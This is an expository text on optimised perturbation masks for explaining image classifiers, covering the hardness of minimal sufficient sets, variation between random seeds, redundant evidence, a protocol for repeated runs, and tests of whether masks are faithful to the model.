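Deciding whether a relevant set of at most k inputs exists is the NP^PP-complete problem mentioned earlier. The theorem covers any δ from ½ up to but not including 1. The problem is hard because there are so many candidate sets, about 10²³⁶ for a 28 by 28 grid, and because checking a single set exactly can mean going through every way to fill in the remaining inputs.

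Sampling largely removes the second difficulty. A test with 220 random fillings can distinguish a set that works with probability at least δ from one that falls short of δ by 0.1 or more, and it is right at least two times in three. Repeating the test makes errors rarer. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the limit on approximating the smallest set holds even when this margin is allowed.

Their proof builds a logic puzzle into the model. The model outputs 1 if its first group of inputs solves the puzzle, or if every input in a second, much longer group is 1. The actual input is all ones, so the output is 1 either way. If the puzzle has a solution, the few inputs that encode it are enough to form a relevant set; otherwise, the set must include nearly all of the long group. An algorithm that could even roughly estimate the size of the smallest relevant set would therefore reveal whether the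 puzzle has a solution, and no one knows an efficient way to determine that for every puzzle.

A network trained on photographs is unlikely to contain such a puzzle, and Wäldchen and colleagues point out that problems that are NP-hard in general are regularly solved in practice. The theorem describes how difficulty grows with the number of inputs, so it sets no limit for a particular grid of 784 cells. It also allows any set of inputs, however scattered.

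Restricting the type of model can make the problem easier. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proves that the same decision problem is in NP for decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple tests. But *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that related explanation problems are NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks with binary values.

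A failed search therefore can't prove that no smaller mask exists, and a proof is practical only for small problems. With a fixed blurred background and a 7 by 7 grid, there are 19,649 ways to keep one, two or three cells. Testing them all takes about two and a half minutes at 8 milliseconds per forward pass. If none reaches the target score, no mask of three whole cells or fewer can. Extending the test to five cells raises the number of masks to 2.1 million and the time to nearly five hours.

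## Whether a second run gives the same mask

Most mask searches use random numbers, so running the same program twice on the same image can give two different masks. Depending on the method, chance may affect the starting mask, the noise and shifts at each step, or the content that replaces removed pixels. Someone who sees only one mask can't tell which details a second run would reproduce.

### Why two runs disagree

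Two masks for the same prediction can differ because one search stopped at a worse mask, because both masks are equally good, or because the searches had different settings.

In the earlier deletion example, the search from one start reached a loss of 0.2, while the search from another stopped at a worse mask, a blank map with a loss of 1. A better optimiser would remove this disagreement, and comparing the two losses shows which run to discard.

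Equally good masks appear when the same function, f = min(1, m₁ + m₂), has a preservation objective. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit kept, the loss is 0.1 × (m₁ + m₂) − min(1, m₁ + m₂). Two searches with small steps, one from (0.9, 0.5) and one from (0.5, 0.9), go as follows:

| | Start of run A | End of run A | Start of run B | End of run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.7) |
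| Penalty | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.86 | −0.90 |

The score is flat at both starting masks, so at first only the penalty changes the mask, lowering both values at the same rate until they add up to 1. Lowering either value by another 0.01 would reduce the penalty by 0.001 but the score by 0.01, so the search stops there. The final gap of 0.4 between the two values is therefore left over from the starting mask. Someone who saw only run A would conclude that the first feature matters more than twice as much as the second, and someone who saw only run B would conclude the reverse.

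A better optimiser would not remove this disagreement, because every mask whose values add up to 1 has a loss of −0.9, and no mask has a lower one. Forcing the values towards 0 or 1 leaves only (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are still tied. Starting every run from (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5) each time, but other masks still have the same loss. A program that always returns the same mask may therefore just be breaking a tie the same way each time.

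Two searches with different settings optimise different objectives, so each may have found the best mask for its own objective, and their losses are not comparable. The remedy is to rerun both searches with the same settings before drawing any conclusion about the model.

### Changing the seed, the blur and the number of rounds

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much saliency maps change when a user changes a setting that is usually chosen arbitrarily. They used four classifiers (GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each) and 1,735 ImageNet images that all four labelled correctly. Adversarial training uses images altered to make the network fail, which makes it less sensitive to small changes in pixel values.

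One study of Fong and Vedaldi's search compared the default blur radius of 10 with 5 and 30, and the default 300 rounds with 10, 150 and 450. It also tested the effect of the random seed by replacing the centred starting disc with random starting masks and comparing the map from one seed with the maps from four others.

They measured similarity in three ways. Spearman correlation checks whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order. A second measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. The third, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averages the results, with 1 for identical maps. When only the seed changed, the results were:

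| | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet, adversarial training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM between seeds | 0.741 | 0.957 | 0.722 | 0.948 |
| Localisation error | 0.239 ± 0.146 | 0.288 ± 0.073 | 0.265 ± 0.189 | 0.293 ± 0.094 |
| Deletion score | 0.128 ± 0.028 | 0.122 ± 0.009 | 0.206 ± 0.052 | 0.141 ± 0.012 |
| Insertion score | 0.535 ± 0.040 | 0.400 ± 0.018 | 0.618 ± 0.056 | 0.433 ± 0.023 |

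The number after each ± is the standard deviation across seeds for a single image, averaged over all images. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the deletion score of one image typically varied by a quarter of its average value.

An SSIM of 0.74 is hard to interpret on its own. Windows where both masks are blank count as perfect agreement, so two small masks on different objects can still have a high SSIM. The localisation error is easier to interpret. A box either matches the object or doesn't, so a standard deviation of 0.189 over five seeds means whether the box matched depended on the seed for roughly four images in ten.

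LIME's maps were less alike between seeds, with an SSIM of 0.59 on GoogLeNet and 0.56 on ResNet-50. Its insertion scores varied about as much as the mask search's, so maps can vary more without their scores varying more.

The number of rounds matters because the search doesn't always settle. On a photograph of a studio couch, the mask for the ordinary ResNet-50 was stable at rounds 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at rounds 289, 309, 319 and 449. The default is to stop at round 300, between two of the noisy rounds. The loss also fluctuated, so the instability comes from the search and not from different masks having the same loss. A remedy that adds little computation is to keep the mask with the lowest loss and return it instead of the last one. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the search settled after about 10 rounds.

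As the blur radius grew, masks for the ordinary ResNet-50 became noisier and more scattered, while masks for the adversarially trained one became smoother and more compact. A radius that gives clean masks for one model may therefore not give them for another.

Bansal and colleagues found that masks for the adversarially trained classifiers were more consistent under all three changes. Averaged over the three similarity measures, they were 1.22 times as consistent between seeds. The quick convergence suggests that the search is easier for these classifiers, though they may also have less redundant evidence. Explaining an adversarially trained classifier does not stabilise the explanation of an ordinary one, because they are different models. Adversarial training reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.9% to 50.9%, and the new network may rely on different evidence.

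### Why an average can stay still while the masks change

Papers usually report a score averaged over a whole dataset. Bansal and colleagues computed this average separately for each setting and measured how much it varied. Changing the number of rounds moved the average insertion score 74 times as much as changing the seed did, and changing the blur radius moved it 16.6 times as much. The seed still matters for individual images, as the table above shows.

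The average score changes little between seeds because the seed's effects on individual images cancel. Suppose one seed gives insertion scores of 0.7 and 0.5 on two images, and another gives 0.5 and 0.7. Each score changes by 0.2, but the average stays at 0.6. If the seed affects each image independently, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks its effect by a factor of about 42, the square root of 1,735. Stopping the search too early probably lowers the score on most images, so averaging doesn't cancel that effect.

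This changes how large the ratios look. Dividing 74 by 42 gives about 1.8, so a shift common to all images would need to be only 1.8 times as large as the typical effect of the seed on one image. The same division gives 0.4 for the blur radius. A change of blur could affect the average far more than a change of seed while affecting any one image less. These figures estimate only the common shift, since changing the blur also has effects that vary from image to image and cancel in the average.

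The factor of 74 also depends on the range of settings compared. If the comparison included the 10-round search, as the similarity test did, much of the variation may come from stopping the search very early.

Dataset averages remain useful for comparing methods. In Agarwal and Nguyen's test on 2,000 images, the average deletion scores of MP2 and Fong and Vedaldi's search differed by 0.012. At the seed variation measured for ResNet-50, chance would change such an average by only about 0.001. But scores for a single image typically vary by 0.052 between seeds, so a difference of 0.012 between two masks could be due to the seed alone.

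Even the score for a single image can stay the same when the explanation changes completely. In the two-feature example, runs A and B produce different masks, but both keep the score at 1.

### Newer measurements

Trędowicz and colleagues measured the overlap of the masks themselves. They ran SEAMS with five seeds on a vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. After marking every pixel with a mask value of at least 0.5, they divided the number of pixels in both masks by the number in either. This ratio, called intersection over union or IoU, is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share nothing. For masks that preserve a class probability, they found:

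| Masks compared | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, different seeds | 0.617 | 0.841 |
| ConvNeXt, different seeds | 0.601 | 0.836 |
| Vision transformer and ConvNeXt | 0.127 | 0.266 |

If two masks are the same size, an IoU of 0.617 means that they share 76% of their pixels, so about a quarter of each mask changes between runs. The correlation of 0.84 makes the masks look more stable than that.

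Every SEAMS search starts from the same uniform mask, so when Trędowicz and colleagues describe their masks as stable across random initialisations, the seeds changed only the distractors, the blur and the random crops and shifts. A test with different starting masks would probably find less agreement, particularly in photographs with several objects of the same class, where any one of them may be enough to preserve the model's output.

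They attribute the low overlap between the two networks' masks to differences in the evidence the networks use, since changing only the seed causes much less disagreement. That is reasonable, but some of the difference could arise when a picture contains two regions that would each be enough for both networks to recognise the class, because one search may settle on the first region and the other on the second. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels from the transformer's masks, ConvNeXt's class probability was 53.6%, compared with 58.8% for the transformer. The masks therefore transfer fairly well, although randomly scattered pixels gave ConvNeXt 43.9%.

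Trędowicz and colleagues ran the search three times for their comparison with other methods and took the median at each pixel. This removes noise if the three masks mark the same object. But if each run marks a different strawberry in the basket, every pixel has a mask value near 0 in at least two runs, so the median is blank. The mean has a similar problem. For x₁x₂ under deletion, the masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of 0.10, while their mean, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.35.

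Arora and colleagues ran their search for language-model subnetworks with three different seeds and scored each subnetwork by how much of the model's preference it recovered. Averaged over twelve combinations of task and model, the score was 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.038. But for Llama on the harder of two sets of ARC questions, the standard deviation was 0.426. The main results use a seed that scored 2.99 in that case, while the other two averaged about 2.26. These scores don't show whether the three runs chose the same components.

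Changing the replacement can also make masks more consistent. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen ran MP2 with masks of 28 by 28, 56 by 56 and 112 by 112 values on 1,000 images and compared every pair of results. MP2 was more consistent with an inpainter than with a blur on all three similarity measures. This comparison tests sensitivity to mask size, not random variation between runs. The inpainter also changes what the mask measures, so greater consistency doesn't establish that its masks describe the classifier better.

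The most careful research on repeated runs is about SHAP, a method that estimates each feature's average contribution over many subsets of the features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain the same prediction five times and compare all ten pairs of results. In one example, a model refuses a loan. One run lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons, and another run lists savings, the checking account and credit history for the same refusal.

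Hwang and colleagues found that the ordinary distance between two sets of SHAP values can be small even when the most important features change, and that high confidence didn't guarantee a stable explanation. They also found that summarising the reference data into clusters made runs agree more, but the explanations could differ sharply from those computed with the full data. A fixed starting mask likewise makes runs more repeatable without necessarily making the answer better.

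### One image with several sufficient regions

Ties would be a curiosity if real classifiers seldom had redundant evidence. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for it directly with the Oregon State group's beam search over 7 by 7 patches, applied to the VGG network. They call a region a minimal sufficient explanation if it keeps more than 90% of the original confidence and no smaller region inside it does. Their widest search kept 15 candidates at each step. The share of images with a given number of such regions was:

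| Regions found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch in common | 79% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| At most one patch in common | 59% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 2% |

So about three images in ten had several regions if the regions could share one patch. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the same group's retrospective, also gives about 30%, although it says there were 5,000 images and the original paper says 50,000. Another table in the original paper gives two as the most common number of regions with no patch in common. That can't be right for the full set of images if 79% of them have only one, so the lower counts seem safer.

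The true numbers could be higher, because beam search can miss regions. It builds them from patches that a saliency map ranks highly. When Shitole and colleagues widened the search from 3 candidates to 15, the share of images with only one region fell from 65% to 59% in the second row.

Later papers assume that an image may have several minimal sufficient regions. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) collects as many of them per image as its beam search can find. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) compares classifiers by their minimal sets of pixels, using the first set its search finds for each image. When an image has several such sets, two classifiers could appear to disagree because the search found a different set first for each.

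### An unstable method or redundant evidence?

One can interpret the disagreement between masks as a fault in the method. Fong and Vedaldi's search fluctuates instead of settling, and I-GOS reaches lower losses with the same objective. An explanation that depends on a random number also seems a poor basis for a medical or legal decision. On this view, the second mask is an error that better optimisation should remove.

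The other explanation is that the classifier has several ways to recognise the object. Shitole and colleagues' regions support this, because keeping just one of them and blurring the rest of the image leaves the confidence high, regardless of how the search found that region. In one photograph of a school bus, a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, but removing that patch also left the confidence high. A single preservation mask would be an incomplete explanation for such an image, however well the search worked.

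A user study also suggests that the extra regions contain real information about the classifier. Participants saw two versions of an image with different parts hidden and guessed which one the classifier would score higher. On images with several sufficient regions, they were right 57% of the time without an explanation and 86% of the time with a diagram of several regions. Single maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS didn't significantly change their accuracy. The diagrams took about 70% longer to use. They also showed the effect of removing patches from the regions, so the benefit doesn't come only from showing more than one region.

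Each reading is probably right for some images, and sometimes both are right for the same one. Minimal sufficient regions can differ in size, so an area penalty can give them different losses, but the difference may be tiny. Three extra patches out of 49 correspond to 48 values of a 28 by 28 mask, which add only 0.005 to the loss at Fong and Vedaldi's default area weight. A search that returns the larger region has missed the best mask, but it has still found a region that is enough for the classifier.

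Running the opposite objective helps to distinguish redundant evidence from a poor search. When evidence is redundant, as in min(1, x₁ + x₂), preservation has several equally good masks but deletion has a single best one. If preservation runs settle on different regions while deletion runs agree on a mask that covers all of them, redundant evidence is the likely cause. If the runs disagree under both objectives and their losses differ widely, the search is more likely the cause.

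### The contour's nine starting points

Karimzadeh and colleagues present their contours as more consistent from run to run than the alternatives. For the test with nine starting positions mentioned earlier, a figure overlays the nine final contours, which differ slightly along the boundary. Karimzadeh and colleagues don't give an overlap score or run the same test on a pixel mask, so the figure can't show that contours are more consistent.

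The result is still encouraging for images with one main object, because some of the circles had to move a long way to reach the object. A contour with 13 parameters also can't vary in fine detail, so its runs should agree more closely than those of a free pixel mask. But nine successes don't rule out exceptions. If one random start in five led to a different object, there would still be a 13% chance that none of the nine starts did.

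Harder cases would include photographs with two similar dogs, or with a small object far from the starting circle. Karimzadeh and colleagues used several contours on images with several objects, and in one of their examples the contours failed to cover the objects.

### Small changes to the image

*ConceptSMILE* (2026), which explains models of eye photographs through concepts such as blood vessels, uses "consistency" for agreement between repeated runs on the same image and "stability" for agreement when the image is slightly altered. It found that consistency varied with the concept and the dataset, so a single consistency figure for a method could be misleading.

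Bansal and colleagues tested the stability of plain gradient maps by adding random noise to each image. The Spearman correlation between the maps before and after the noise was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained classifiers as for ordinary ones. This figure doesn't apply to optimised masks, because a mask search uses many gradients and smooths the result.

Trędowicz and colleagues also report a stability test, but it measures how easily the prediction changes when someone alters the marked pixels, not whether the mask changes. They attacked 100 images by changing only the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest, and recorded how often the classifier's label changed. With the classifier ViT-B/16 and changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, the attack succeeded on 85.2% of images for SEAMS and 98.8% for integrated gradients. They count the lower rate in favour of SEAMS, but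 one could argue that altering the pixels a classifier depends on most should make an attack easier.

To test directly whether the mask is sensitive to small changes in the image, one could add faint noise or shift the image by a pixel, confirm that the class probability has barely changed, and run the search again. One would then undo any shift and compare the new mask with the old one. The baseline is the overlap between masks from different seeds on the unaltered image. If different seeds give an IoU of 0.62, an IoU of 0.60 after the alteration is little evidence that the mask is sensitive to it, while 0.20 would be clear evidence.

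### A protocol for repeated runs

The number of runs depends on how rare a mask one wants to detect. If an alternative mask turns up in a certain share of runs, the chance that every run misses it, or that every run finds only it, is:

| Share of runs that find the alternative | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

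Five runs are enough to notice an even split and are a reasonable minimum for each image in a large study. Ten or more are worth the computing time when a decision depends on one explanation.

IoU is a better overlap measure than correlation or distance for small masks. In the two-feature example, run A gives (0.7, 0.3) and run B gives (0.3, 0.7). Their cosine similarity, another common measure, is 0.72, although each run ranks a different feature first. If each run's mask keeps only its top feature, the IoU is 0.

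An IoU should be compared with the value expected by chance. Two randomly placed masks that each cover a fraction a of the image have an IoU of about a/(2 − a). That is 0.05 for masks of 10%, but 0.67 for masks of 80%, which is higher than the overlap between SEAMS runs. Objects also tend to be near the centre of photographs, so comparing masks from unrelated images gives a stricter baseline.

The following procedure covers the causes of disagreement described above:

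1. Fix the model, the image and all settings, and record them. They include the objective, replacement, penalty weights, mask resolution, number of rounds and stopping rule. Retraining the model is a separate test, and Hwang and colleagues use separate seeds for the model and the explanation for this reason.
2. Give each run a new seed and a different starting mask, with some of the starts away from the centre.
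3. Compute the loss of every finished mask with the same noise and shifts. Set aside runs with a clearly higher loss, and report how many there were.
4. Keep the same number of top-ranked pixels from each remaining mask, so that differences in size don't lower the overlap. Compute the IoU for every pair, and report the median, the lowest value and the chance level. Five runs give ten pairs, but these are not ten independent measurements.
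5. Group masks that overlap strongly, and show one mask from each group. Don't average across groups.
6. Test each group's region by keeping it alone, then remove all the regions together. If each region is enough alone and the score collapses only when all of them are gone, the model has redundant evidence.
7. Halve and double the blur radius and the number of rounds, one at a time, and report these results separately from the variation between seeds.
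8. For a dataset, report the typical variation between runs on one image as well as the variation of the average.

With invented numbers, a report for one image might read: "We ran the optimisation ten times with different seeds and starting masks, and set aside one run because its loss was high. Of the remaining nine masks, six were on the left dog and three on the right, with losses between −0.88 and −0.87. The median IoU was 0.66 within a group and 0.01 between groups, compared with a chance level of 0.05. The probability stays above 0.85 with either dog alone and falls to 0.03 when both are removed."

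## Testing whether the mask is faithful

A mask is faithful only if it correctly shows what the model's output depends on, and ten runs can produce the same mask without it being faithful. Fong and Vedaldi make faithfulness measurable by treating an explanation as a rule that predicts the model's response to certain inputs. One such rule is that rotating the picture doesn't change the answer, and counting the rotated pictures for which it fails shows how faithful it is. An optimised mask also gives a rule, either that blurring a region will make the score collapse or that keeping only that region will keep the score high.

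We can check a mask's prediction by making the edit, which is an advantage over a gradient map, since a gradient map implies nothing definite about any edit large enough to see. But the search has already made this edit hundreds of times, adjusting the mask until it worked, so a good rule should also hold for edits that the search never tried.

### A score that the search has already optimised

A mask trained to lower the score will do well on the deletion score, because the two measure nearly the same thing. Qi and colleagues compared three kinds of map on 5,000 ImageNet images at full resolution:

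| | Deletion, VGG19 | Insertion, VGG19 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.0482 | 0.4158 | 0.0468 | 0.4962 |
| RISE | 0.1082 | 0.5139 | 0.1196 | 0.5637 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0663 | 0.2551 | 0.0907 | 0.2921 |

On ResNet-50, as on VGG19, the mask beats RISE on deletion but loses on insertion, which its search does not optimise. The test also favours the mask because it replaces removed pixels with a blurred image, as the mask's search does, while RISE computes its map from images with parts set to zero.

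A route planner that minimises distance will do well in a test of distance because its routes are short. Similarly, the mask does well in this test because removing pixels in its order does make the probability collapse. But that doesn't show that the classifier relies on those pixels when the photograph is intact.

Methods that don't optimise a mask can also get misleading deletion scores. Integrated gradients, for example, beats RISE on deletion, but its insertion score is only half as high as RISE's. Its top-ranked pixels are scattered, and removing scattered pixels can damage a picture without removing any one piece of evidence.

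With a 28 by 28 mask, Fong and Vedaldi's method has a deletion score of 0.1056 on VGG19, almost the same as RISE, and its insertion score rises to 0.5335. Much of the method's lead on deletion therefore seems to depend on control over single pixels. The comparison isn't exact, because Qi and colleagues score each map at its own resolution, and revealing larger blocks is enough to raise the insertion score.

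### Edits that the search did not make

Fong and Vedaldi tested their masks on 5,000 images. They blurred each mask further, which wipes out fine patterns, and applied a threshold so that every pixel was either kept or removed. They then filled the removed region with a constant colour, noise or blur. The search had used only blur, but GoogLeNet's class probability fell quickly with all three fillings as they raised the threshold.

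This is good evidence that the masks do not depend on a delicate pattern or on one particular replacement, but weaker evidence that they mark the right region. A higher threshold removes more of the image, so the probability would eventually fall for any mask.

Another of their tests compares regions by size. They thresholded the maps from several methods, drew the tightest box around what remained and blurred the contents. Their own masks needed the smallest boxes, on average, to suppress the score by 80, 90, 95 or 99%. An adversarial mask would gain little in this test because the box discards its fine pattern. But the test still deletes regions by blurring them, as the search for the mask did.

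A simple control for almost any mask is to slide it to another part of the image, or flip it, and make the same edit there. The moved mask has the same area and edges but hides different content. If the score falls as far as it did with the original mask, we learn very little from the mask's position.

Changing the replacement can also reveal how much the mask depends on its background. Trędowicz and colleagues placed finished SEAMS masks on two backgrounds and measured the class probability:

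| Photograph | Blurred background | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Carousel | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| Spaniel | 0.932 | 0.341 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 1.000 | 0.261 |

The carousel mask is enough on either background. The coucal mask is enough only with blurred surroundings, and Trędowicz and colleagues take the difference between the two backgrounds as a measure of how much it relies on the coarse layout that survives blurring. That is plausible, but a grey background also adds sharp edges, which can lower the probability on their own. Scoring the fully blurred image would show how much the blur contributes.

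### Randomising the weights

A map can look convincing just because it traces the outlines in the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes replacing a model's learned weights with random ones and computing the map again. A map that barely changes can't show what the model has learned.

Fong and colleagues ran this test on extremal perturbations for VGG16, using photographs of a junco, some corn and an Irish terrier. They randomised the layers one after another, from the output back towards the input. After they had randomised all three of the final, fully connected layers, VGG16 could no longer classify anything, but the masks still marked the objects. The masks looked random only once the randomisation reached the convolutional layers.

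Fong and colleagues' explanation implies that the mask was still faithful to the randomised network, even though that network had become useless. In their account, the remaining convolutional layers still respond to parts of objects, and each output of the randomised network is a random mixture of those responses. They computed the mask for whichever output was most active, and that output did depend on the object.

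If this explanation is correct, a mask that closely fits the object is weak evidence that the network has learned anything about the class. The test can detect a map that doesn't depend on the weights, but a map that passes may still be unfaithful. Fong and colleagues also judged the masks by eye, using only three pictures.

Trędowicz and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test, in which they randomised every weight at once. Over 100 images, the masks before and after had an average IoU of 0.042, far below the roughly 0.6 they measured between seeds on one trained network. This version is the easiest to pass because a network with random weights gives a class nearly the same probability whatever the image shows, so almost any mask preserves that probability.

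Adversarial images provide a subtler test, because they change the classifier's prediction while the weights stay the same and the picture looks the same to a person. Fong and Vedaldi trained a small network to distinguish masks for adversarial images from masks for clean ones, and it was right 93.6% of the time. The masks therefore depend on more than the visible content.

Fong and Vedaldi also applied the masks to 5,000 adversarial images, and this restored the classifier's original label 40.64% of the time. The result needs a control, since blurring any large region would remove some of the adversarial noise.

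### Retraining on masked images

When the score falls after a deletion, the cause may be the lost evidence or just the strangeness of the edited image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, designed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to separate the two:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the saliency method.
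2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images.

Masked images are normal inputs for the new network, so a large fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels held information the rest of the image lacks. Several popular gradient methods, including integrated gradients, were no better at finding such pixels than random selection.

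However, ROAR measures information in the dataset, and the original model may not use all of it. Suppose every image contains two features that always agree, and the original model uses only the first. A faithful mask marks the first feature. After that feature is removed, the retrained network learns from the second and stays accurate, so ROAR gives a correct explanation a low score.

Computation time is also a problem for optimised masks. At six seconds per image, it would take one card almost three months to produce masks for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, before any retraining.

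### Planting the evidence in advance

Someone who builds a dataset can decide which feature a model has to rely on. For example, one could choose red or blue at random for each photograph, paste a square of that colour somewhere in it, and use the colour as the label. Nothing else in the photograph then predicts the label, so a faithful mask should mark the square.

Experimenters still need to check that the trained model uses the square as intended. Recolouring the square should flip the prediction, but changing the rest of the photograph should not. The GNNExplainer experiments had no such guarantee for their planted houses. Each class also needs its own colour of square, because if one class meant "no square", a mask could not mark the evidence for it.

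A method that finds a single small square could still fail on redundant evidence. A harder test uses two squares of the same colour, either of which is enough for the label. A deletion mask should then cover both squares, and a preservation mask only one. If the label requires both squares, a deletion mask should cover only one, and a preservation mask both. A method that passes all these tests may still fail on ordinary photographs, where the evidence may be spread over textures and large shapes.

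### The pointing game

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the region that people marked for an object of the class. Extremal perturbations need some preparation, because a mask of zeros and ones has no highest point. Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum. On VGG16, the percentages of hits were:

| | PASCAL VOC, all images | PASCAL VOC, difficult images | COCO, all images | COCO, difficult images |
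|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 75.1 | 50.8 | 45.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 49.0 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 45.9 |

Always pointing at the centre of the image is correct for 69.6% of the PASCAL VOC objects, so an accuracy of 88% is less impressive than it sounds. Results on the difficult images, where the objects are small and other classes are present, are more informative.

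The pointing game measures agreement with people about where objects are, so a mask that correctly shows the model relying on the road beside a car would count as a miss. Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their masks to be competitive, because a deletion search may find a small part of the object or a misleading association. On about 20,000 COCO images, their masks scored 37.49% and contrastive excitation backprop scored 50.95%, yet blurring the bumper that contrastive excitation backprop had highlighted made "truck" more probable.

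The ranking of methods changes with the test. I-GOS came second to RISE in Qi and colleagues' pointing game but had a far better deletion score. A good pointing-game result shows that a map can distinguish between classes in a crowded picture, but it isn't evidence that the classifier relies on the marked pixels.

### Objection: the classifier never saw images like these

Most classifiers are trained on whole photographs, so their response to a picture that is half blurred or grey may have little to do with their behaviour on ordinary images, as when greyed-out photographs were labelled "jigsaw puzzles". On this view, masks describe how a classifier responds to images that never occur in use.

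The score of a masked image is a fact about the model, but most people want to know how the model treats ordinary images. Comparing equally strange edits is a better answer to the objection that the score fell only because the masked image is strange. If the mask lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and the same mask moved elsewhere lowers it only to 0.8, strangeness alone can't explain the difference. This doesn't remove the objection entirely, since a hole over the object may be strange in a different way from a hole in the sky.

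One can also train the classifier on masked images, so that the images it is tested on resemble its training data. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) do this in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, training a mask predictor and a ResNet-18 classifier together on both masked and whole images. They fill the removed parts with noise that has the same average and spread as the image. On ImageNet, the classifier reached 68.02% accuracy on masked images and 69.76% on whole ones, compared with 70.22% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

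The objection mostly does not apply to this classifier. However, the mask explains a new model, so the method cannot help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use. Formby and colleagues also caution that the masks show what was sufficient for a prediction and are not a complete account of the decision.

### Objection: the marked pixels mean nothing to a person

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, found that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's small images still made confident predictions with 95% of the pixels hidden. People could not recognise anything in the remaining 5%. A minimal sufficient mask may therefore look like noise even when the search has worked correctly.

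But the model may be at fault, rather than the mask. These scraps consist of unaltered pixels, unlike an adversarial example. Carter and colleagues also found that the patterns are real regularities of the dataset and are enough for high accuracy on test images. A mask that marks them may correctly show that the classifier needs very little of the image, and that it relies on different features from those a person would look for.

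I would not treat every meaningless mask as a discovery about the model, and the evidence does not require it. A subset of pixels that gives a confident prediction on its own may play no part in the prediction for the whole image. Removing the subset from the whole image is a partial check. If the score falls, the prediction depended on those pixels, but a score that stays high does not rule them out, because they may be one of several redundant sources.

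Coarse grids and smoothness limits exclude scattered pixels from the search, so they produce compact masks even for a classifier that could classify the image from such pixels alone. A sensible-looking extremal perturbation is therefore no evidence that the classifier lacks this weakness.

### Objection: the mask can give away the label

A mask conveys information through its shape as well as through the pixels it keeps. Suppose we train a mask predictor and a classifier together on photographs of dogs and cats. The predictor learns to keep a single pixel of plain sky, in the top left corner for a dog and in the top right corner for a cat. The classifier learns to identify the animal from the pixel's position, and it is right every time.

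The pixel this mask leaves visible contains no evidence, and the position of the hole encodes the whole answer. The mask still scores very well on the usual measures, because it is tiny and preserves the prediction. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that methods which train the two networks together can learn codes of this kind. Their remedy, EVAL-X, scores masks with a separate network trained on randomly masked images. Random masks are unrelated to the label, so that network can't learn the code.

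Formby and colleagues' method has the same general design, in which the predictor receives the whole image before the classifier receives the masked one. The classifier must also recognise whole images, which makes it harder for the predictor to encode the class in the mask but doesn't rule this out. A test like EVAL-X would help to show whether it happens.

The leak also affects ROAR. If a good saliency method marks every dog, removing the marked pixels leaves dog-shaped holes, and the new network can learn to recognise the holes. Accuracy then stays high, which makes the method look poor.

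A search on a fixed classifier is much safer, because the classifier never trained on masks and had no chance to learn a code. It can still leak in another way, by hiding contrary evidence. Take a chest scan with a shadow that suggests pneumonia and a clear area that counts against it:

| Visible parts | Both | Shadow only | Clear area only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of pneumonia | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

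A search that maximises "pneumonia" keeps the shadow and reaches a score of 0.9, while one that maximises "healthy" keeps the clear area and also reaches 0.9. Either mask alone would persuade a reader that the model was nearly certain, when its score for the full image was 0.5. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't Be Fooled*, showed that explanations made for a chosen class can make that class look more likely than it is. They recommend explanations that keep the predicted probabilities close to those for the full input. The rate-distortion objective and SEAMS do something similar when they match the original score, since 0.9 is as far from 0.5 as 0.1 is.

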